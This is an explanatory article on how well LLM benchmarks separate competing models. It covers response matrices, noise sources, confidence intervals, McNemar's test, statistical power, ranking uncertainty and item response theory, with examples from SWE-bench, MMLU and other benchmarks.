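# How well a benchmark separates competing AI models: separability, discriminative power and item response theory

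## What it means for a benchmark to separate models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Evaluators run an AI model, now usually a large language model (LLM), on every item and average the scores. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by these averages. People use leaderboards to choose between models, so a benchmark helps them only as far as its scores distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Researchers call this property separability, discriminative power or resolution, depending on how they measure it. Many of their methods come from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with test design.

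*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of a leaderboard on which model A scores 78.3% and model B scores 77.5%. Gaps of this size are normal. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks from real GitHub projects, the top score rose 13 times in 2025. The median rise was 0.8 points, or four tasks, according to *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026).

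A benchmark table shows whether model A did better than model B on a particular set of items on one occasion. Most readers also expect the higher scorer to do better on their own work, which is not on the test, so they treat the items as a sample from a much larger population of similar ones. For that expectation to be justified, the gap has to be larger than luck in the choice of items would produce, and the items have to call on the ability the reader cares about. Truong and Koyejo (2025) raise the same problem in *AI Measurement Science* with scores of 86% and 84% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Before drawing a conclusion, they ask what MMLU measures, whether a single number can describe it, whether other questions from the same field would give the same ranking, and how much of the gap is error. They distinguish scoring from measuring, and an evaluator who cannot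 answer these questions has only scored the models.

### The response matrix

Every leaderboard score is computed from a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per item. Each cell records how that model did on that item. Here is an invented example, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
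| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

A leaderboard would print only the last column, which doesn't show which items the differences come from. A leads B only because of item 4, and leads C only because of item 3. B and C have the same score but pass different items. Item 2 separates D from the other models but doesn't help order A, B and C. Only the weakest model passes item 5, so a test designer would want to check whether its answer key is wrong.

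Every model passes item 1 and fails item 6, so neither item separates the models or affects their order. Without these items, the scores would be 75%, 50%, 50% and 25%. The percentage gaps would be wider, but A would still lead B by only one item, and the evidence for that lead would be no stronger.

The pattern seen with models B and C also occurs at full scale. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 sets of published results on SWE-bench Verified. The two leading systems each solve 396 of the 500 tasks. Both solve 378 and neither solves 86, so those 464 tasks contribute nothing to the comparison. Of the remaining 36, each system solves 18 that the other does not.

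Truong and Koyejo sort the matrix's rows by score and its columns by how many models pass. When models broadly agree on which items are hard, the passes then gather on one side of a rough diagonal. The invented table is already sorted this way, and item 5 breaks the pattern. A clean diagonal suggests that one underlying strength could account for most of the results, an idea that item response theory expresses as a formula.

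Real matrices vary widely in size, and some have fractional or empty cells. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, lists a matrix of 48 models by 12,257 items for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and one of 128 systems by 89 items for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Fractions appear when a task gives partial credit or when the evaluators ran it several times. The matrix for LiveCodeBench, which collects problems from programming contests, is 88.8% full because older models took earlier and shorter versions of the test. On agent tasks, a row represents a model together with its scaffold, the surrounding program that supplies tools and decides what to do after an error, so a difference between two rows may come from the scaffold.

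### Three questions behind one word

The word "separates" covers three questions, and a benchmark can do well on one of them and badly on another.

One issue is whether the models would finish in the same order if the test were repeated. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes two reasons they might not. Data noise comes from which items happened to be in the test, and prediction noise comes from a model answering the same item differently on different runs. Wang's example of data noise is a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Suppose each model always gives the same answer to the same question, so there is no prediction noise. A model that knows half of the larger population of questions will still score about five more or five fewer from one set of 100 to the next, so a lead of two is little evidence that the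 second model is better. Evaluators can average out prediction noise by running each item many times, but they need more items to reduce data noise.

Which kind of noise matters depends on what the score is for. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions like them. Data noise affects only generalized accuracy. NIST tested 22 LLMs and notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the right target when only those exact questions matter, as in Wang's example of a driving test with a published question list, but this is true of few AI benchmarks.

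A benchmark can rank models in the same order every time and still be wrong about the ability it is named for. Task 15 of bAbI, an older reasoning test, is meant to measure simple deduction, such as working out what Jessica is afraid of if she is a sheep and sheep are afraid of mice. Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, grouped 1,000 of its items by which models passed and failed them. The groups matched the correct answers almost exactly, with one for "sheep", one for "wolf" and one for "mouse" and "cat". The models' results apparently differed partly because of a tendency to name certain animals. A model whose tendency happened to match the answers would win again on new items of the same kind, and more data would only make the wrong conclusion seem more certain. To check whether a ranking is correct, researchers need something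 from outside the benchmark, such as a ranking they already trust or a simulation in which they set the models' strengths themselves.

How well a benchmark separates models depends on which models are compared and how strong they are. In the data of Liu and colleagues, 94% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks have mixed results across all 134 systems, with some systems passing and some failing. Among the top ten systems, all solve 285 of the tasks and none solves another 51, which leaves only 164 tasks, or 33%, that separate any of the ten.

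### Standard errors, resampling and rank correlations

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between that score and the one the model would get on the whole population of items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula for pass-or-fail items as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of items. HumanEval, a coding test, has 164 items, so a model that passes half of them has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. When the model is run once per item, the formula includes both data noise and prediction noise.

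A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh items, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true average. If the leaderboard in the opening example used 1,000 items, both scores have a standard error of 1.3 points, and the intervals run from 75.7% to 80.9% for A and from 74.9% to 80.1% for B. The two intervals overlap from 75.7% to 80.1%. If the models had answered separate sets of items, each set would need about 20,700 items for a gap of 0.8 points to clear the usual 95% threshold. A paired comparison, which compares the models item by item on the same items, usually needs fewer.

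The formula assumes that the items are independent, but often they are not. DROP is a reading test with 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions at once. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the shared passages and 0.44 without, so ignoring the grouping would have made the score seem about three times as precise as it was.

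Bootstrap resampling replaces the formula with repeated computation. From a benchmark of 500 items, a computer draws 500 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It scores and ranks the models on that draw, then repeats the procedure thousands of times. Miller considers this unnecessary for a plain average, where the formula is enough. The bootstrap is very convenient for ranks, though, because they are not averages.

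Overlapping confidence intervals alone are a poor reason to call two models equal, because the models' order can still be stable. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for document-search models, reports how often models swapped places across 2,000 resamples of its tasks. Models about 1 point apart virtually never swapped, while models about 0.1 point apart swapped in 31% to 45% of resamples. Yet a single model's confidence interval extended 2.1 points to either side on average. The order can hold despite the overlap because every model is scored on the same resampled tasks, so a hard sample lowers all the scores together.

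The order is much less steady at the top of SWE-bench Verified. Two systems tie for the lead, but Xu and colleagues found that they kept first place in only 30.5% and 29.0% of 5,000 resamples, while the third-place system came first in 26.4%. These figures probably make the ranking look a little less stable than it is, because each resample drew only about 268 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and smaller draws are noisier. Xu and colleagues chose smaller draws because the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable when models are nearly tied. Even so, the three systems have such similar chances of coming first that the benchmark does not reliably rank them.

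Rank correlations measure how far two orderings of the same models agree, for instance a benchmark's order and one from human votes. The two common versions, Spearman's and Kendall's, both run from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for full agreement. Spearman's is the ordinary correlation coefficient with ranks in place of scores. Kendall's takes the number of pairs of models on which the orderings agree, subtracts the number on which they disagree, and divides by the total number of pairs. For example, the rankings A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D agree on five of the six pairs, and have a Kendall correlation of 0.67 and a Spearman correlation of 0.80.

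Two rankings can correlate highly and still disagree about the best models. If two rankings of ten models differ only in that the top three are reversed, their Spearman correlation is still 0.95 and their Kendall correlation 0.87, yet the model that one ranks first is third in the other. Both correlations tend to be higher when the pool ranges widely from weak to strong models, so a high value is little evidence that the rankings agree on closely matched models at the top.

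### Why item-level results need to be public

From two average scores and the number of items, an outsider can work out a rough standard error and little else. They need the full matrix of item-level results to tell whether B and C passed the same items, which items separated no models, and how often the order flips under resampling. Every benchmark run produces this matrix, but evaluators routinely throw it away once they have the average, as Jiang and colleagues point out. Stanford AIMS Lab names this as the main obstacle in medical AI, where most leaderboards publish only overall accuracy. SWE-bench is a partial exception. For its Multimodal version, ten of the 22 submissions recorded only how many tasks the system had solved, not which ones, so Liu and colleagues had to leave them out.

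Jiang and colleagues want the release of item-level data to become the norm, and they built an archive, OpenEval, to show that it can be done. It holds more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items from 444 models, with between 11 and 252 models per dataset. They used it to examine 567 MMLU items with results from 66 models. On one item, success correlated strongly (0.84) with performance on the rest of the test. On two others the correlation was near zero or negative, and some models that did well elsewhere did worse on them, which average scores would not have revealed.

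There are two main objections. The first is the extra work. Jiang and colleagues reply that the responses already exist, so nobody has to run a model again. People would still have to convert, check and upload files, and maintain a shared archive over the long term, which Jiang and colleagues admit needs sustained effort. The more serious objection is contamination: once items are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and later scores become worthless. Jiang and colleagues answer that developers can filter out only the items they know about, and they propose holding some items back, restricting access to registered researchers, or publishing after a delay. They concede that nobody has yet shown how well these safeguards work. But the objection applies mainly to the text of the questions and answers. A table of passes and failures that identifies each question only by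 number gives developers nothing useful to train on, and it is enough for most of the calculations in this section. The corrected standard error for DROP also requires a label showing which questions share a passage, which publishers can add without revealing the text.

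## The chance that a benchmark puts two models in the right order

Suppose model A is better than model B at the kind of task a benchmark samples, and both attempt the same n items. The probability of correct ordering is the chance that A gets the higher score. It rises with the true gap between the models and with the number of items. For a given gap, it is lower when the models get different results on more of the items.

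### Deriving the formula

On each item, subtract B's result from A's. The difference is 1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes, and 0 if both pass or both fail. Its average over the whole population of items is the true gap, δ, and its standard deviation is σ. The gap on the leaderboard is the average of n such differences, so from one set of items to the next it varies around δ with a standard deviation of σ/√n. With a few hundred items its distribution is usually close to a normal curve, and A finishes ahead when the draw from that curve lands above zero. Hence

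probability of correct ordering ≈ Φ(δ√n/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z. Two equal models have δ = 0, and Φ(0) is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

The value of σ follows from how often the models disagree. A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. The squared difference is 1 on every discordant item (one that only one of the two models passes) and 0 on all the others, so its average is the discordant share, q. This gives

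σ² = q − δ².

For close models δ² is tiny, and σ² is almost exactly the discordant share.

In an invented example, a benchmark has 500 items, A's true pass rate is 88%, B's is 87%, and the two disagree on 10.8% of items. Then σ² = 0.108 − 0.0001 = 0.1079 and σ = 0.328. The formula gives Φ(0.01 × 22.4/0.328) = Φ(0.68), or about 75%. On average, the models disagree on 54 items, of which A wins 29.5 and B wins 24.5, and chance can easily erase a lead of five items. Because the formula treats scores as continuous, it counts half of all ties as correct. A finishes ahead about 73% of the time, level 4% of the time and behind 23% of the time.

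The benchmark would need about 2,900 items to raise the chance to 95%, or four times as many if the true gap were half a point.

Much of this precision comes from giving both models the same items. If A and B each took a separate set of 500, one of them could draw an easier set, and the chance of the right order would fall to 68%. Reaching 95% would then take about 5,900 items per model. Pairing helps more when the models tend to get the same items right and wrong. The two leading systems on SWE-bench Verified disagree on 7.2% of tasks. Two models with that much disagreement and a true gap of 1 point would come out in the right order 80% of the time.

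### McNemar's test

In practice, an evaluator has the results but doesn't know the true gap between the models. The standard way to check whether two models differ on shared pass-or-fail items is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the discordant items, which one model passes and the other fails. If the models are equally strong, each is equally likely to be the one that passes a discordant item.

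Suppose the 500-item test produced 54 discordant items, of which A won 30 and B won 24. The exact test's p-value is the probability that 54 fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly in either direction, which is about 50%. By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if the p-value is below 5%, which here would require a split of at least 35 to 19, a lead of 3.2 points. With five or fewer discordant items, the exact test cannot reach significance, because even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 6.25%.

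A quicker version replaces the coin-toss calculation with a normal approximation. It divides the squared difference in wins by the number of discordant items, here 36/54 = 0.67, and compares the result with the significance threshold of 3.84. The two versions can disagree near the threshold. Kotawala found one pair of models on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, whose difference was significant by the approximation (p = 0.049) but not by the coin-toss test (p = 0.054). For the other six close pairs, both versions and two further methods found no significant difference. Wang shows algebraically that, with enough discordant items, the coin-toss test, the bootstrap and a direct calculation of the variance all reduce to nearly the same formula, which explains why they normally agree.

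### Probably right, but not significant

The benchmark puts the models in the right order if A finishes even one item ahead. For the result to be significant, A's lead must be so large that two equal models would rarely produce it. In the running example, that takes an observed lead of about 3 points, although the true gap is only 1. The table gives the chance of a right order and the chance of a significant lead for tests of different lengths, with the gap and the disagreement unchanged.

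| Items | A scores higher | A's lead is significant (two-sided 5% test) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 5% |
| 500 | 75% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 16% |
| 2,900 | 95% | 37% |
| 8,500 | over 99% | 80% |

How strong the evidence must be depends on the decision. Someone choosing between two models at the same price should normally take the higher scorer, even if the difference is not statistically significant. That model is more likely to be the better one, and if the true gap is 1 point, a wrong choice loses only 1 point of accuracy. A developer who wants to announce an improvement needs stronger evidence. Two equal models rarely get exactly the same score, so without a threshold, a new model that was no better than the old one would have about an even chance of being announced as an improvement.

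The 75% is calculated from a true gap of 1 point, and nobody knows the true gap, so it is also wrong to place 75% confidence in every 1-point lead on a leaderboard. Using the observed gap instead is especially risky for the model at the top of a long table, which probably got there partly by luck.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warn in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that significant results from short tests tend to exaggerate the true difference (a Type-M error, for magnitude) and sometimes favour the wrong model (a Type-S error, for sign). In the running example with 500 items, a significant lead for A overstates the true gap by a factor of at least about three, and about one significant result in 25 favours B.

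### Power and the minimum detectable difference

Power is the chance that a test gives a significant result when there is a real difference of a stated size. Card and colleagues brought power analysis to natural language processing, the field from which LLM evaluation grew. Miller did the same for LLM benchmarks in 2024, together with a general case for error bars. Both use the common target of 80% power, and the smallest true gap that reaches it is the minimum detectable difference:

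minimum detectable difference ≈ 2.80 × √(q/n).

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, the extra margin needed for 80% of results to pass that threshold. For the running example, the formula gives a minimum detectable gap of 4.1 points. Solving it for n shows that detecting the true gap of 1 point takes about 8,500 items. Kotawala uses a similar calculation to compare the number of items needed to separate a pair of models with the number a benchmark has.

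Many benchmarks have been too small to detect the gains that people claimed on them. For each test in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, Card and colleagues estimated the smallest improvement on the best model of May 2020 that the test could detect. MRPC, with 1,725 items, could detect a gain of 1.62 points, but papers that claimed a record on it had improved on their baselines by only 0.63 points on average. QQP, with 390,965 items, could detect a gain of 0.11 points, and the average claimed gain was 0.36. They estimated that only 46% of the published comparisons they collected had adequate statistical power.

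Miller's worked example suggests that a new benchmark should have at least 1,000 items. In the example, 969 items are needed to detect a gap of 3 points between two models whose item scores have a correlation of 0.5, assuming no prediction noise. That is a reasonable minimum for telling a clearly better model from a worse one. But the top models on a leaderboard are often about 1 point apart, and detecting a gap that small takes nine times as many items under the same assumptions.

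A benchmark has no single minimum detectable difference, because that difference depends on the discordant share, the proportion of items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about long videos, reports a 3.0-point gain from adding extra evidence to the model's input and a 3.5-point gain from changing how the system selected video frames. The smaller gain stood out more clearly from the noise because adding evidence changed the outcome on far fewer items, between 2.5% and 7.5% of them. According to the audit, a finding of "no significant difference" between frame-selection methods on 200 items is very weak evidence that the methods perform equally well.

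*PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, makes a similar calculation with a stricter 1% threshold. Its top five systems disagree on 3.6% of the 322 items on average, which makes the detectable gap 3.6 points, but no two of them are more than 2.8 points apart. For a single language, with about 26 items, the formula gives a detectable gap of 34 points for systems that disagree on a quarter of the items. That gap is impossible, because two models' scores can't differ by more than the share of items on which they disagree. The formula gives impossible figures when the normal approximation fails, and the sensible conclusion is then that the test cannot reliably separate the pair. *PolyRoute* therefore does not rank systems by language.

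### Data noise and prediction noise

Measured as variances, Wang's data noise and prediction noise add up to the total noise in a score:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Data variance is the variance across items in a model's chance of passing. Prediction variance is the variance between runs on the same item, averaged over all items. A model that always passes half of the items and always fails the rest averages 50%, as does a model with a 50% chance of passing each item. Both have a total variance of 0.25, but it is all data variance for the first model and all prediction variance for the second.

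The variance of the difference between two models' scores also splits into data variance and prediction variance. Pairing, or comparing the models on the same items, reduces data variance because an item that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. It does not reduce prediction variance, because the models' random choices are independent. Evaluators have to reduce that part by averaging over several runs.

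Wang measured these components for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. For most benchmarks the standard error of the paired difference was about the same as the standard error of one model's score:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A).

The standard error of the difference between two LLMs' scores would be about 1.4 times as large if they were tested on separate items. Wang explains the pattern with a simple statistical model in which two equally strong LLMs have the same chance of passing any given item, and these chances follow a particular beta distribution, clustered near 0 and 1. The paired variance is then p(1 − p), where p is the average score, so two close LLMs should disagree on about p(1 − p) of the items. For LLMs that score 88%, that is 10.6%, close to the 10.8% in the running example.

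The rule is useful for judging a leaderboard that publishes only averages, but it is an approximation. Wang notes that it fails on multiple-choice tests when models do little better than guess, because their results are then closer to independent. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, provides a separate check with six small models that scored between 24% and 29% on MMLU-Pro. Their individual standard errors were 1.10 to 1.17 points and the paired standard error was 1.28, so the rule slightly underestimated the paired error. It can also overestimate that error by much more. The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified both score 79.2%, so the rule implies that they disagree on 16.5% of tasks, but they actually disagree on 7.2%.

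Wang illustrates the gain from pairing and averaging with HumanEval's 164 items and models that pass about half of them.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Observed gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate comparison, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Separate comparison, averaged runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired comparison, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired comparison, averaged runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

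The last column shows the gap an evaluator would have to observe. For 80% power, the true gap has to be about 1.4 times as large, which is roughly 16 points with the weakest method and 3 to 6 with the strongest.

Averaging helps so much because prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part. When Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model, the data part was about a sixth of the prediction part. With one answer per task, the observed gap between those runs was 1.7 standard errors, which is not statistically significant. Averaging over five successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) raised it to 3.5.

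Each extra run per item, however, reduces the variance of a single model's score by less than the one before. In an example of Miller's, where the chance of passing varies evenly from 0 to 1 across items, two runs per item cut this variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs could cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against making the model less random just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can turn prediction noise into data noise, which extra runs cannot remove.

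Wang recommends averaging for most controlled experiments but lists cases in which the average is the wrong thing to compare:

- Suppose A has a 60% chance of passing every item and B has 90%. If users take the most common of many answers, both models approach 100%, and B's large lead disappears.
- Suppose A has a 10% chance on every item, while B always passes half of the items and never passes the others. B leads by 50% to 10% on average. But if users can check answers reliably, as with formal proofs, they can keep asking A until it succeeds, and A eventually solves everything while B stays at 50%.
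- With enough runs, a consistent difference becomes significant however small it is. An evaluator therefore also has to decide how large a difference matters.

### Items that come in groups

All of these formulas treat items as independent draws, so their results are too optimistic when items are grouped, as they are in DROP. The items in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, are also grouped, since its 2,500 items are 250 problems, each in several languages. Miller found that allowing for this grouping raised the standard error of a model's score from 0.86 to 1.62 points. When two models are compared, the correction has to use the item-by-item differences between their scores, because pairing may already have removed some of the variation that grouped items share. If the standard error of the difference grew by the same factor of 1.9, the chance of a correct order in the running example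 would fall from 75% to 64%.

The choice of groups also determines what a ranking applies to. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, analysed 15 models on MMLU's 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. They gave each model a confidence interval for its rank by counting how many others were significantly better and how many were significantly worse. When they treated all 570,000 question-wording combinations as independent, the models were clearly separated. When they treated the 57 subjects as the sample, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. The second analysis is the relevant one for judging how the models would do on a new subject. Changing the prompt wording affected the ranking much less than changing the subject.

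To deal with differences that are statistically significant but trivial, Neuhof and Benjamini also suggest setting a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and testing whether the gap is larger than the margin instead of larger than zero.

### From one pair to a whole ranking

A ranking is right only if every pair in it is in the right order, so it is less likely to be right than any single comparison. If we add a model C to the running example, 1 point below B, and assume that the item-by-item differences have the same σ for every pair, A has a 75% chance of beating B, and B has the same chance of beating C. The chance of the full order A, B, C is only about 52%. This is lower than 75% × 75% = 56% because a lucky draw for B helps it against C but also helps it overtake A.

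With ten models spaced 1 point apart, the chance of a perfect ranking is below 24%, because 24% is the chance of ordering just five separate pairs correctly (first and second, third and fourth, and so on), and a perfect ranking requires more. Even with 2,900 items, enough to give each neighbouring pair a 95% chance of being in the right order, the chance of a perfect ranking would be between 55% and 77%.

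The chance of a false discovery also grows with the number of pairs tested. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models, which form six pairs. Testing every pair at the 5% level produced at least one false "significant" difference in 19% of simulations. The rate would have been 26% if the tests were independent, but tests that share a model tend to produce false positives together. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. It lowered the error rate to 4.2%. Holm's correction gives the same protection but is less strict, because it applies the full division only to the smallest p-value and relaxes the threshold step by step for the others.

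Mandujano Reyes then compared the six small models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly before correction and three after it. The correction lowers power. With ten models and 45 pairs, a Bonferroni correction raises the number of items needed to detect a 1-point gap in the running example from 8,500 to about 18,000.

An evaluator who checks the table as results come in, and stops once the leader seems clear, is also more likely to be misled by chance, because each check is another opportunity for a false lead to appear. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models and checked them 200 times. Standard rank intervals, designed to be wrong 5% of the time, were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test used to construct them.

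The alternative method starts with every possible ordering of the models, including ties. There are 13 for three models and 545,835 for eight. For each pair of models, it tracks the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets, item by item, that one will outscore the other. If the bet is wrong, the winnings are unlikely ever to grow large, no matter how often the results are checked. The method discards an ordering when the bets against it have won too much, and reports only what the remaining orderings agree on. In the same simulation, 1.6% of runs produced a false statement.

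Khosravi and Huo also applied it to the twenty best of 395 models on an old public leaderboard. Halfway through MMLU, it had confirmed the order of 50% of the pairs, but halfway through ARC-Challenge, a much shorter science test, it had confirmed none. These figures concern the models' order on the complete benchmark, not on new items, so they show only how soon an evaluator can stop testing.

### The probability that one model is better

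The ordering formula assumes a true gap between two models and gives the scores they are likely to get. A leaderboard reader already has the scores and wants to know the chance that model A is truly better, which Bayesian methods can calculate. These methods start with a prior, which describes which true values are plausible before the test, and update it with the results.

Suppose that before the test, every value of A's true share of discordant wins was equally plausible. Given the 30–24 split above, the probability that A is better is then 79%. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 50% for the same data. The two figures are compatible because the p-value measures something different, the chance that two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven.

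Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend such methods for small benchmarks. The CLT, or central limit theorem, is why averages of many items follow a normal curve. Their procedure draws thousands of plausible pass rates for each model and takes the share of draws in which A's rate is higher as the probability that A is better. When both models answer the same items, another version accounts for the correlation between their results. In their simulations with 100 items, normal-curve intervals meant to contain the true pass rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. If a model passes all of 20 items, the normal-curve interval has zero width, which implies that the model could never fail.

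The weak point is Bowyer and colleagues' uniform prior, under which a pass rate of 10% is as plausible as one of 90%. When a developer releases a slightly modified model, a small gap between the old and new versions is far more likely than a large one. A prior that reflected this would lower the 79% towards 50%.

With more informative priors, very few items can be enough. In *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025) measured six OpenAI models' chances of passing each question, then used those models as a scale on which to place new ones. The most likely position had a probability of at least 65% with 20 questions, but below 50% with ten or fewer. However, the six reference models scored from 14% to 82%, about 14 points apart on average, so finding a model's place among them is much easier than separating two close competitors.

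Other Bayesian work deals with repeated runs on a fixed set of questions. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes using the results either to report the probability of superiority for each pair or to rank the models by a cautious lower estimate of their ability instead of their average. In *Don't Pass@k*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) measured how many runs a stable ranking takes. They calculate their confidence that a pair is in the right order as Φ(z), where z is the observed gap divided by its standard error. This has the same form as the ordering formula.

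Hariri and colleagues ran tests on simulated models with known strengths. Two of these had true pass rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on a set of 30 questions. After 80 runs of the whole set, the better model was ahead in 83.7% of simulations, and it took 199 runs to reach about 95%. They then ran real models 80 times on four mathematics competitions. With 11 models, the ranking settled after an average of 27 runs on one competition and 44 on another. With 20 models, it did not settle within 80 runs on any of the four.

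These probabilities cover prediction noise only, so the 199 runs establish which model is better on those 30 questions, not on others like them.

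## Item response theory: difficulty, discrimination and information

The formulas for ordering two models treat items as interchangeable draws from a population, but some items separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. Test designers first measured these differences with simple counts and correlations. They later developed item response theory (IRT), a family of formulas that put test takers and items on one scale.

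### Pass rates, item correlations and KR-20

An item's pass rate is the share of tested models that pass it. To check whether stronger models are more likely to pass an item, evaluators correlate models' results on it with their scores on all the other items. They exclude the item itself because any item correlates with a total that includes it. A cruder measure, the discrimination index, is the pass rate of the highest-scoring models minus that of the lowest-scoring models. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) applies this index to MMLU questions and treats values above 0.20 as acceptable.

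A negative correlation can reveal an error in the answer key. In the invented response matrix, only the weakest model, D, passes item 5. Models A to D score 4, 3, 3 and 1 on the other five items, so the correlation between passing item 5 and the score on the rest is −0.93. Suppose the item is multiple choice and the key lists the second option when the third is right. The three stronger models choose the third option and lose the point, while D chooses the second and gains it. Correcting the key changes the correlation to +0.93 and the models' total scores from 67%, 50%, 50% and 33% to 83%, 67%, 67% and 17%.

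A negative correlation is a reason to read the item, but a wrong answer key is only one possible cause. With four models, the correlation could easily be due to chance. The grader may also be at fault. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a school mathematics problem on which the automatic grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", although the question itself wrote prices with two decimals. On a safety test, a prompt used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better. A good item can also show a negative correlation if it tests a skill that the rest of the benchmark hardly covers.

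The KR-20 coefficient, which Kuder and Richardson published in 1937, describes the whole test:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p)/s²),

where K is the number of items, p is each item's pass rate, and s² is the variance of the models' total scores. If the items had nothing to do with each other, s² would equal the sum of the item variances p(1 − p), and KR-20 would be zero. When the same models pass item after item, the totals spread out and KR-20 approaches 1. In the invented matrix, the item variances add up to 0.875. With the faulty key s² is only 0.5, which gives a KR-20 of −0.90. With the corrected key s² is 2.25 and KR-20 is 0.73.

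Testers usually reject KR-20 values below 0.70, but the coefficient depends heavily on who takes the test. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated a judge that graded answers against checklists and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. Similarly, a benchmark can have a high KR-20 across a mixed pool of models and a low one among the top ten, with the same items. A long test of several skills can also have a high KR-20, so a high value doesn't prove that the items measure one thing.

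### Four models, one parameter at a time

An 80% pass rate may mean that an item is easy or that the models tested are strong. Item response models try to separate these two explanations by assigning each AI model an ability, θ, and each item its own parameters, such as difficulty and discrimination.

The simplest is the Rasch model, or 1PL (one-parameter logistic), named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Its only item value is the difficulty, b:

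P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

P, the chance of a pass, is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher. The units are logits, or natural logarithms of odds. If one model is a logit ahead of another, its odds of passing are 2.7 times as high on every item. Rasch called this property specific objectivity. Where it holds, evaluators can compare two models that took different parts of a benchmark, provided they have already measured the items' difficulties on one scale.

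Truong and Koyejo point out that an AI model without random sampling may give the same answer to an item every time. The chance P is then best read as the share of similar items the model would pass, rather than its pass rate over repeated runs of one item.

Under the Rasch model, the number of items a model passes contains all the information its results provide about θ, so it doesn't matter which items it passed. Truong and colleagues also give the converse, that the Rasch model must hold if items are independent given ability and the total score is a complete summary. Every item should then correlate positively with the total. A leaderboard that uses average accuracy as a complete summary of a model's ability therefore relies on a strong assumption, and negative item correlations are evidence against it.

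The 2PL adds discrimination, a, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

If an item's discrimination, a, is 0.5, a model half a logit above the item's difficulty has a 56% chance of answering correctly, and a model half a logit below has a 44% chance. If a = 2, the chances are 73% and 27%. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), which fitted the 2PL to students' answers, lists guessing, ambiguous wording and irrelevant complexity as common reasons for low discrimination. All three also occur in AI benchmarks.

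The 3PL adds a floor, c, for models that pass without the ability the item is meant to test:

P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Blind guessing gives a floor of c = 0.25 on questions with four options and 0.10 on MMLU-Pro questions with ten. A fitted floor can be higher. Truong and colleagues noticed that many LLMs favour "All of the above" when it is offered, and that it is usually the right answer. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) treats unusually high floors as a warning that models may have seen the items in training.

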